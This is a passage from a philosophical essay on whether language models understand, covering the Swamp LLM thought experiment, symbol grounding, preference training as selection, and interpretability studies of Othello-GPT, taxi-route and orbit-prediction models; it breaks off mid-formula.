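Nicholas Shea weakens the requirement. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. Shea also allows a state to gain a function by having helped the system itself to survive. If Swampman sees a car coming and jumps clear, the states that guided the jump have begun to gain functions. This makes the theory much easier to believe, because Swampman might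 lack thoughts only briefly. Still, he would behave no differently during that time than afterwards.

Another response is to define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have a function as soon as they exist. Critics have attacked this account heavily. It is also hard to apply to a language model, which doesn't reproduce and has no biological fitness.

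### The same weights by accident

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe a language-model version of Swampman, which they call Swamp LLM. One model goes through normal pre-training and post-training. The other gets its weights at random, and by coincidence every one matches the trained model's.

The coincidence would be far less likely than anything that has ever happened by chance. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights, each stored as 16 binary digits, and a coin toss settles every digit. The chance of a match is then 1 in 2ⁿ, where

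n = 16 × 10¹¹ = 1.6 × 10¹²

That is 1 in a number with about 480 billion digits. As with Block's table, this doesn't make the example useless.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the trained model can have referential grounding, a connection between an inner state or word and the thing in the world it is about. They deny that the Swamp LLM has it, for two reasons. Its states carry no information about the world, at least when it first exists, because nothing in the world has affected them. They also have no functions, because no training selected them, so they cannot succeed or fail at anything. The trained model makes a mistake if it says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the Swamp LLM does not, even though we can read its sentence as false, as we could if ants had traced it.

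Now imagine that the Swamp LLM has the same weights as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a doctor asks it about the pregnant woman with abdominal pain. It suggests asking about visual disturbances, just as Claude did, and suppressing its preeclampsia features changes the suggestion in the same way. The two models therefore match on every prompt and in every experiment. On the ability view, we have no reason to treat them differently. The same is true on the inner-organisation view, unless we follow Williams in using a model's training to decide what its states represent. If the doctor knows that the weights match, she has no reason to trust the Swamp LLM less, because whatever researchers have learned about Claude's reliability also holds for the Swamp LLM. History can be excellent evidence about a model that nobody has examined, but here it adds nothing. The two models can differ in meaning only if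 having the right history is part of what meaning is.

The first reason for denying the Swamp LLM grounding stops applying soon after people start using the model. Its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is then active when they mention the bridge and inactive when they don't, so it carries information about what they are discussing. The second reason, the model's lack of functions, still applies, though Coelho Mollo and Millière think even a brief period of further training would start to give it some. But such brief training might change the weights so little that hardly any answer would be different. They reply that whether a system has meaningful states is a separate question from how impressive its output is, because many simple organisms have such states and a complex system could produce impressive output without them.

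Presumably the further training would give functions only to the states it selected. They say something similar about a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the weights of a fully trained one. Any states that were grounded by post-training in the fully trained model would be ungrounded in this one. So a Swamp LLM that had a little training on questions about tides might have meaningful states about tides but none about bridges, though it would answer questions about both equally well. On Shea's more generous account, it might need no training at all. If a company keeps the model running because its answers are good, one could argue that the features behind those answers have helped the model survive, as Swampman's jump helped him.

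The result is even stranger if names refer through chains of use. Suppose a user asks the Swamp LLM what Gödel proved, and it uses his name in its answer. If models can pick up names at all, it could have picked this one up from the user, as Luke picked up "Peano" from what he read. If the user instead asks who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and the model replies "Gödel", nothing connects that name to Gödel, because the user hasn't mentioned him and the model has never come across him. Yet the second answer is at least as good a sign as the first that the model understands the subject.

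Coelho Mollo and Millière make a small exception for logical words. They accept that the meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences people use it to make. The Swamp LLM would handle those inferences exactly as the trained model does, so its "and" doesn't seem to need a history. The exception doesn't cover words for things in the world, such as "Paris" or "uranium".

### Knowing Alex

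History seems to matter most when a model has to understand a particular person, such as the AI therapist's patient Alex. Chen and colleagues discuss a similar patient, Alex B, whom the system has never met, and compare the case with Putnam's Twin Earth. As in Putnam's case, it is tempting to let history decide and say that the system understands only Alex.

Suppose, though, that Alex B. sits down with the AI therapist one day and it takes her for Alex. It says that she told it last week about a quarrel with her sister. She did have such a quarrel, but she never told the therapist. Its advice suits her as well as it would have suited Alex. The therapist's history explains why its states are about Alex, and so why it was mistaken about who was in the room, but that history doesn't make its grasp of her troubles any worse. One could say that the therapist doesn't yet understand Alex B. but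 already has nearly everything it needs to understand her.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that historical connections can deepen understanding. A system trained on pictures as well as words plausibly understands strawberries better than one trained only on words, because strawberries have influenced it in more ways. But the pictures would probably also improve its internal model of strawberries and what it can do with that model. To test whether history itself matters, we have to hold everything else fixed, as the Swamp LLM case does. The intuition that history deepens understanding is then much weaker.

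They think history plausibly matters more when people use AI systems as companions, teachers or therapists. A patient may well care that the system listened to her and not to someone just like her. But that could be a reason to value the relationship without being a reason to think the system understands her better.

### From meaning to understanding

Nothing so far shows that the Swamp LLM fails to understand. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their paper does not address whether language models understand anything. They think that having grounded states may be a crucial step towards understanding but is unlikely to be enough for it. Chen and colleagues know of no general account of understanding based on history. Anyone who wants one has to add a premise, and the most obvious argument goes like this:

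1. None of the Swamp LLM's states or words are about the tides.
2. A system understands the tides only if some of its states or words are about them.
3. So the Swamp LLM does not understand the tides.

The second premise moves the argument from meaning to understanding. It is attractive because it is hard to see how anyone could understand the tides without being able to think about them. It is close to true by definition on the inner-organisation view, which explains understanding partly in terms of representations. But many people who hold that view will reject the first premise. Neither Yetman's conditions for representation nor Freeborn's requirements for understanding include anything about the past.

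Someone who holds the ability view can reject the second premise and say that answering well about the tides is enough. A defender of the historical view will reply that the Swamp LLM's answers are right only as we read them, so the understanding is ours. This reply is convincing for the ants, which might produce one true sentence by luck and never another, but much less so for the Swamp LLM, which would keep giving good answers to questions nobody had asked before. The doctor can read the words "visual disturbances", but she didn't come up with the suggestion.

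Even if both premises are true, they make history only one requirement for understanding among others. The programmers of Block's table knew what every stored reply meant, so the history of its words meets that requirement, but the table still doesn't seem to understand them.

Another possible premise comes from Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen, who says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". We assume that someone who says it is raining has felt rain and perhaps regretted forgetting an umbrella. This requirement would count against many language models, whatever their history. But Swampman can feel the rain and put up an umbrella from his first moment, so being embedded in the world in this sense doesn't require a past.

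Another possible premise is that nobody can come to understand something by sheer luck. Pritchard requires understanding to come from a reliable source or method, and the Swamp LLM's weights came from neither. This premise has the advantage of not depending on any theory of meaning. Kvanvig, who describes a reader learning about the Comanche through a lucky series of misreadings, would reject it. But he also requires a person's picture of a subject to fit her evidence, and the Swamp LLM began with no evidence. It is also unclear how much the luck should count against the model. Its weights arose by accident, but once they exist, its next good answer is no more accidental than the trained model's.

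## Can training on text connect a model to the world?

The history view is easy to apply to the Swamp LLM, which has no past. An ordinary language model has a past, but it consists almost entirely of text. The model learned about tides and strawberries from what people wrote, without encountering either. Anyone who thinks that history determines what a model's states are about has to say whether training on text is the right kind of history.

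### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised the question in 1990, when most AI programs still worked with hand-written symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he imagined having to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. You look up one string of symbols and find more strings, which you look up in turn, without ever discovering what any of them means. If you already speak another language, the task is extremely hard but might be possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on languages they knew and on their experience of the world. If Chinese has to be your first language, Harnad thinks you could never do it, and a program that has only symbols is in that position. He used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not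 just to the people who read them.

His own solution relied on the senses. To recognise horses, a system would store copies of the shapes horses cast on its eyes and learn which features distinguish them from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" would then name whatever had those features. Once a system has enough such words, it can learn others from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

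Few words need this direct connection. Harnad (2023) reports in *Vector Grounding?* that about 1,000 are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A woman blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people because she already has grounded words in which to understand them, whereas a model that has only text has no grounded words. Harnad's argument requires only that we can't get all of our vocabulary from other words, though the figure is awkward for him in one way, since it implies that we could get most of it that way, much as a model does.

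### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar thought experiment to language models. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may sound sensible, but it has never connected words such as "coconut" with the things they refer to.

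Bender and Koller distinguish form, such as marks, sounds or bytes, from meaning, which links form to something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot in principle learn meaning.

They also predicted that the octopus would be stuck if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so they drop the prediction and suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. This change doesn't undermine the argument, which is about whether the octopus's signals mean anything to the octopus, not how good they are. But it does make the argument less persuasive, because it is harder to feel that an octopus doesn't know what it is saying when its instructions produce a working catapult than when it is making small talk.

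### Two arguments in one phrase

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarizes the charge as being that models recombine pieces of language into fluent text in ways that may have no connection with meaning. People who repeat the phrase often conflate two arguments. The first is that text contains no link to things, so nothing a model learns from text could be about things. The second is that a model only has to predict the next word, so it can contain only shallow statistics about words.

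The argument that the training task is too simple is much weaker. Evolution also worked by a simple criterion, favouring whatever left more descendants, and it produced eyes and brains. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives the example of predicting "viewest" after Shakespeare's "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". A model could do this from memory if it had memorised the line, but models can memorise only a small part of their training text. They have to guess the rest, and they guess better if they have learned how the meanings of words are related.

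None of this answers the argument that a model trained only on text has no link to the world. The octopus is superintelligent, so its insides are presumably far from simple, yet Bender and Koller claim that no amount of intelligence would make up for the missing link. A simple state can also be about something, as the frog's response to flies seems to be. Researchers who find elaborate structure inside a model have therefore refuted the claim that it contains only shallow statistics, but they still have to show that the structure is about anything outside the text.

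### How uranium gets into the text

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that training on text can connect a model to the world. They argue that for a state to be about a thing, it must carry information about that thing and have acquired the function of doing so through selection. They don't require the system to have eyes or hands. They think Harnad's solution ties words to images but doesn't explain how the images connect to the world. This is slightly unfair to Harnad, who wanted a system that could recognise and handle the things themselves, but it explains why they don't think adding a camera would be enough.

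It is easy to explain how text carries information about the world. Texts about Paris carry information about Paris because people who had been there wrote many of them, and other writers relied on what those people said. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and are connected to it through a long chain of other people. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that models are connected to things through earlier uses of language, in the same way that people often are.

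Harnad would say that our chains end in someone who already has grounded words, whereas a model depends entirely on such chains. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this dependence is a substantial difference between models and living things. However, it doesn't prevent information from reaching the model. A rumour carries as much information about a fire to someone who has never seen one as to a retired firefighter, even if the firefighter can do more with it.

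### Training on people's preferences

It is harder to show that a model's states have the function of carrying this information. A language model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a further task in which success depends on what the world is like, and they find the clearest case in post-training.

Suppose that developers show judges pairs of answers and ask which is more accurate. To the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the model has given both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the judge prefers "Canberra". A common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

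−log σ(β[log(p/p₀) − log(q/q₀)])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to the preferred answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, while q and q₀ are the corresponding probabilities for the rejected answer. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀ and q equals q₀, so the bracket is zero and the whole quantity is about 0.69. If training raises "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.2, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. With β set to 1, the quantity falls to about 0.22.

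Inner states that help the model tell capitals from other large cities help reduce its prediction error over many questions about capitals, so training preserves or strengthens them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have acquired the function of tracking facts about the world. The model needn't be very accurate for this to be true, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

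Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning should determine whether there is meaning, since pre-training accounts for most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, as they do about the Swamp LLM, that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters. In a 2026 post about their paper, they add that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, so Grindrod's description of it as marginal may no longer fit.

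Søgaard's objection is more difficult. A pre-trained model could be so good that post-training leaves every weight as it was. On the view he is criticizing, that model now refers to things, while an identical model that skipped post-training does not. Søgaard thinks this leads to absurd results, because developers constantly copy models and keep backups. A defender can say that a copy inherits its functions from the original, as your heart inherits its function from your ancestors' hearts. The unchanged model is harder to explain. One could answer that post-training tested its states and would have altered them if they had led to inaccurate answers. But then its states have come to be about the world without any of its weights changing, which most people will find as hard to accept as the verdict on Swampman.

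### Predicting text by tracking facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone could be enough. People can describe any fact in a great many ways, so a model saves space by storing the fact once and working out the wording separately. Suppose there are 200 people, each of whom lives in one city, and 1,000 ways of saying where somebody lives. Memorising every sentence would take

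200 × 1,000 = 200,000 entries

whereas storing the facts and the wordings separately would take

200 + 1,000 = 1,200 entries

Some researchers argue that because models have limited capacity, training will tend to favour internal states that track the facts behind the sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT. They think this happens most readily in domains with fixed rules, such as board games, and only in limited areas of ordinary text.

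They also suggest that a model might briefly gain such a function from examples in its prompt. Researchers have given models a few colour words with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, then asked for the numbers for a new word. Success depends on what the colours are like. But nobody corrects the model while it answers, and its weights stay the same, so it's hard to see what has been selected, unless we count the calculation by which the model settles on an answer as a kind of selection.

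Saving space is a good explanation of why a model would contain a state that matches where each person lives. But it doesn't show that the state's function concerns where they live rather than where they are described as living. If one of them secretly moved, like the Polish capital in Williams's example, the model would still predict the old texts just as well.

### Facts, or what people believe?

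A similar doubt applies to preference training. The formula depends only on which answer the judge preferred and has no term for which city is Australia's capital. If every judge thought the capital was Sydney, the same training would push the model towards "Sydney".

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) uses the theory of selected functions to argue against the claim that models represent the world. It concludes that a pre-trained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

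The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't obviously follow. A child who learns capitals at school gets marks that depend on what her teacher believes. If the teacher is wrong about Australia's capital and the child learns the mistake, we say she has a false belief about Australia, not a true belief about her teacher. One could answer that the child knows Australia exists and could check an atlas, while a model in training can't check its answers independently of its judges. Even so, the example shows that someone's approval can shape a state without being what the state is about.

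The disagreement resembles the one between Millikan and Neander over the frog. A follower of Millikan might say that the model's states represent the facts, since rewarding the judges' choices usually produces accurate answers only because the judges are usually right. A follower of Neander might say that the states can represent only what the training could respond to, which was the judges' approval. Asking the model won't settle this. It may well answer that many people think Australia's capital is Sydney but that it is really Canberra, and it could give this answer whether it represents the fact or what better-informed people believe.

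Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that selection in a language model's training only makes use of the judges' connection to the world. The world corrects frogs directly, because a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry. Cojocariu thinks that the theory of selected functions became credible by explaining animals that feed and flee without language, and that it stops being convincing when the thing selected is a way of producing acceptable sentences.

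This is a good reason not to assume that what works for frogs will work for models. It doesn't settle whether borrowing is a defect, since much of what we know about uranium is borrowed too. Cojocariu's deeper reason is that grounding consists in a creature's own encounters with things, as when a cat tracks a mouse or a child knows cats before she learns the word. No training on text could provide that, whatever it selected for. But this makes the requirement as much about experience as about history, and Cojocariu accepts that no test conducted in language could distinguish a system that met it from one that was merely very good with words.

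Rhee takes a middle position, arguing that a model can refer to things, but only derivatively. It can do so because things in the world shape what people do, people's practices shape language, and training turns the patterns in language into numbers. On this view, the model refers through a pattern of associations rather than by attaching each word to one object. This pattern lets it distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas when the context calls for it.

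"Derivative" can mean two things. It may mean only that the model got its connection to uranium from people, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Or it may mean that the model's words are about uranium only as long as people are there to interpret them. If everyone died and a model kept running, Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that its states were still about uranium, while Harnad would say that they never meant anything to the model. Rhee's chain of causes explains where the connection came from, which is compatible with either answer.

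Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe much the same dependence and draw a more sceptical conclusion. They say that models circumvent the grounding problem by exploiting content that people have already grounded. They count a model's answer to a query as sound when

P_AI ⊆ P_human

where P_AI is the set of claims that a reader would find in the answer, and P_human is the set that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources. Anything in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. This is a sensible standard for someone checking a model's summary of the medical literature. But it builds in the assumption that human sources are what a model has to live up to, and developers can also train models against something other than human opinion.

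### Proof checkers, running programs and robots

Suppose that developers reward a model whenever a proof checker accepts its proof. If the model, its training texts and all its human judges share a mistaken belief about a theorem, the checker will still reject the faulty proof. The training selects for valid reasoning regardless of what people believe, so the claim that a model's states represent only human beliefs looks wrong for what it learns this way. But the proof connects the model only to facts about which statements follow from others. Harnad counts mathematics as part of language because one can apply its rules without knowing what the symbols mean, so he would say that the model is still only defining symbols by other symbols.

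Running the programs a model writes brings a small part of the physical world into its training. If the model writes a program to sort a list, the computer either produces a sorted list or it doesn't, and it may run out of memory on the way. But people usually write the tests, and if they try the program on only three lists, a program that stores the three right answers will pass. Training will then have rewarded looking up stored answers, with little or no selection for the ability to sort.

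Robots come closest to the frog, but giving a model a body isn't enough to connect it to the world. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps that a robot could carry out, but the model wasn't trained on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the robot therefore added nothing to what the model's states were about. They take the same view of pictures. CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, succeeds when it pairs them correctly, and its states don't clearly need any function beyond that matching.

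Their verdict is different for newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. If a state that helps the robot find a cup's handle survives training because the robot then picks up the cup, its history is much like that of the frog's state. But if the robot learns by copying movements that people guided, people have again decided what counts as success, and the case is closer to preference training than it first appears.

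Harnad agrees that a robot that could recognise and handle enough things for itself might mean what it said. So both sides think acting in the world could supply a connection to it, but they disagree about whether a model can have that connection without acting. If Harnad's figure of 1,000 words is roughly right, such a robot could talk about uranium without having handled any.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of a model that uses tools has states about the world: the language model, its planning component, or the whole system while it runs. They also warn that what such a model tracks may not match any human concept. Its training could have selected for a feature of the world that matters for prediction or reward but that we have no word for.

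### Meaning as a place in a network

So far both sides have assumed that meaning requires a connection to things in the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged this in 2022 by applying conceptual role semantics to language models. On this theory, a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts and the inferences it supports. Knowing what a mortgage is, then, is largely knowing how mortgages relate to loans, houses, interest and repayment. According to Søgaard, they also point out that many words that mean something to us don't refer to anything we can identify. If they are right, learning words only through other words, as from a dictionary, could convey meaning, because meaning consists of a rich enough set of connections between concepts.

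The theory works better for "mortgage" than for "water". In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, the word "water" has the same connections to drinking, rain and rivers as it has here, but refers to a different liquid. Piantadosi and Hill can concede this and say that reference is something extra, and that a model may lack it and still grasp much of what words mean.

Word vectors form similar patterns in different languages. If the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are close together in an English model, those for "Hund" and "Katze" will probably be close together in a German one. Researchers have aligned two such sets of vectors and derived a bilingual dictionary without giving the computer any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models' inner structure reflected only how words are related within one language.

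The result suggests that Harnad's learner who already speaks a language could get further than one might expect. It doesn't help the one learning Chinese as a first language, since a German–English dictionary is useless to someone who knows neither language. Matches between a language model and a model trained on pictures are more relevant. Søgaard says these support weak reference, a match with some representation of the world rather than with the world itself. Williams insists that even such a match matters little unless the model's success depends on it.

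### Who disagrees about what

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions, according to whether models grasp relations between words and whether their words refer to things.

| Do models grasp relations between words? | Do their words refer to things? | Who holds this |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Yes | Yes, because their inner structure matches the world's | Søgaard, in earlier work |
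| Yes | Yes, because they have joined our chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard suspects that people in the top row belong in the second, because models draw sensible conclusions from new sentences, which memory can't explain. Searle would stay in the top row, since he denied that running any program could produce meaning, however good its inferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't quite fit the bottom row, because they think predicting text may sometimes be enough.

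Søgaard's view combines the third and fourth rows. Inner structure may fix what colour words refer to, while names depend more on chains of use. This is more plausible than a single answer for every word, because a model's vectors could reflect how red is related to orange, but no comparable structure would make "Peano" name one mathematician rather than another with a similar career.

Søgaard classifies these as views about "semantic understanding", though some of them, like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, concern only meaning. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* instead argues that a system can be competent in dealing with the world without having states directed at it, at least where the competence is understanding. On that view, a model whose states represented only what oceanographers believe about the tides might still understand the tides. If it could work out from those beliefs what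 would happen on a planet with two moons, it would have many of the abilities on Hills's list, and someone who denied that it understood would have to explain what it still lacked.

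## Do trained models build an inner model of their subject? Board games, streets and orbits

On the inner-organisation view, understanding requires both a connection between a model and the world and a structure inside the model that matches its subject and helps produce its answers. Researchers often call this structure a world model. Nobody can fully specify the structure of medicine or everyday conversation, so the clearest experiments use small worlds with known rules, where researchers can check what they find inside a model against the right answer.

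### An Othello player that never saw the board

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves so far doesn't directly show the position, because a disc may have changed colour several times.

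Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to (the four central squares are full from the start). The training data were 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, generated by a computer. Nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board, or told it that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

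Li and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised games by training it again on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. Some positions in the missing games can also arise from other openings, but memorisation would not let the model benefit from that overlap. The model received only moves, so it would have to treat different lists of moves as leading to the same position.

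### Finding the board and changing it

A model could still use shortcuts to predict moves in new games without representing the whole board. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only weight the activations and add them up, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

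A probe that powerful might have computed the board from traces of the moves. But when Li and colleagues used the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, it was wrong about 26% of the time. The difference in error rate between the two models must come from what Othello-GPT learned in training.

The board might also be a by-product that plays no part in choosing moves. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations until the probe's readout changed for one square, such as from white to black. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had kept playing by the original board.

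They then repeated the test with 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce. The model averaged 0.06 errors, against a baseline of 2.59. None of its training games could have reached these boards, so it can't have learned from those games which moves to make on them. This is very good evidence that it uses its inner board to choose moves.

Beckmann and Queloz retell Li's comparison with a crow that listens at a window while two friends play a board game and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves too. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

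### Mine and yours

Only a non-linear probe had found the board, which raised another objection. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with a climate model. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in the model's numbers even if no variable represented a jet stream, and we wouldn't say the model understood jet streams. Intervening doesn't fully answer the objection, because changing the numbers that make up a jet stream would also change the forecast.

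Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that the earlier probes had tested for the wrong property. Othello-GPT mainly tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, whereas one for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only about 75%.

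A little arithmetic explains the gap. Let +1 stand for a black disc, for a disc that is mine and for black's turn, and −1 for a white disc, a disc that is yours and white's turn. Then

colour = owner × turn

A disc's colour (+1 for black, −1 for white) is the product of its owner (+1 for the player about to move, −1 for the opponent) and the turn (+1 for black, −1 for white). A black disc on white's turn, for example, belongs to the opponent, and (−1) × (−1) = +1. A linear probe can add owner and turn but can't multiply them, so it can't work out the colour. Tracking owners also suits the game, because the rules are the same whichever colour is about to move.

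The simpler reading also made intervening easier. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, with 0.10 errors on average, and could erase a disc the same way. This largely answers the comparison with jet streams, since each square has its own simple directions in the activations, and later layers use them.

Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so plotting them roughly reproduces the grid of the board. This is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the grid even in an untrained network, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT uses the arrangement.

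The inner board seems to form in other networks too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

### Local rules and late-game shortcuts

Someone who knows Othello keeps track of the board by applying one rule everywhere, which is to flip any trapped discs. Researchers traced Othello-GPT's calculations in 2024, and their best guess was that it instead combines a great many local rules, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a more compact method. One neuron, for example, becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when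 it is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers correct it.

The model's design may partly explain this. A person updates the board after each move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work through up to 60 moves one after another and has to estimate the whole position in a few steps. This makes the local rules less surprising, but they still don't amount to a general principle. In terms of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, the model has a good grasp of the current state of its world but a much poorer grasp of the rule that governs it.

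The model doesn't always need the board either. If it always used the board to find legal moves, the right board should appear in an earlier layer than the right moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the right moves sometimes appeared first, and did so more often as the game went on. Towards the end, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Yet changing the inner board late in the game still changed the model's moves as predicted, with 0.112 errors on average against 1.988 without the change. The model apparently uses the simpler rule alongside the board.

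### Streets that could not exist

Choosing legal moves can be a very weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking anything, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

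They therefore proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different situations and checks whether the model identifies which continuations are possible in one but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained one model on the shortest routes, a second on routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the length of some streets, and a third on random routes. They then used a probe to try to read the taxi's current intersection from each model's activations. As a practical test, they also replaced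 some of the models' turns with other legal ones, forcing the models off their original routes.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

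A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. The first model looked excellent by ordinary standards, since 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

The low scores may slightly understate what this model learned. It was trained only on shortest routes, which gave it little evidence that legal but wasteful turns were possible, and this could lower its distinction score. But this doesn't explain the compression failures, because two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same shortest way on, and the model often treated them differently. The scores also depend on how probable a turn must be before it counts as one the model allows. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids this sensitive cut-off by testing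 models with sequences chosen to make them fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the third model's routes implied. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional slips alone don't explain these faults, because when the researchers added random errors to genuine routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

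However, this strange map only shows what the streets would have to be like for the model's routes to be possible. Nobody found it inside the model, which may have no single map at all. This model also coped best with detours, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. The strange map is good evidence that the model lacks a coherent map of Manhattan, but it is a poor guide to how well the model can navigate.

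A probe could usually locate the taxi from the activations of each of the three models. But understanding a city's layout also requires knowing where the streets lead, and a driver can know which corner she is on without knowing that. Readable information can therefore be poor evidence of understanding.

Othello-GPT did well on the same tests when it was trained on random games. Li and colleagues had also trained a version on games between experts, from a collection of about 140,000. A non-linear probe could read the board from that version's internal activations with an error rate of 9.4%, but the model did poorly on both compression and distinction, and failed at once when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. The number of training games may explain some of this difference, but training on random data helped with the taxi routes too, probably because it includes situations that sensible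 drivers and players avoid.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers falling stones and the tides.

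In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model would make the same advance. They trained one with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

They then gave it a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. The idea was that a system that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples. Given the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, such as

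F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

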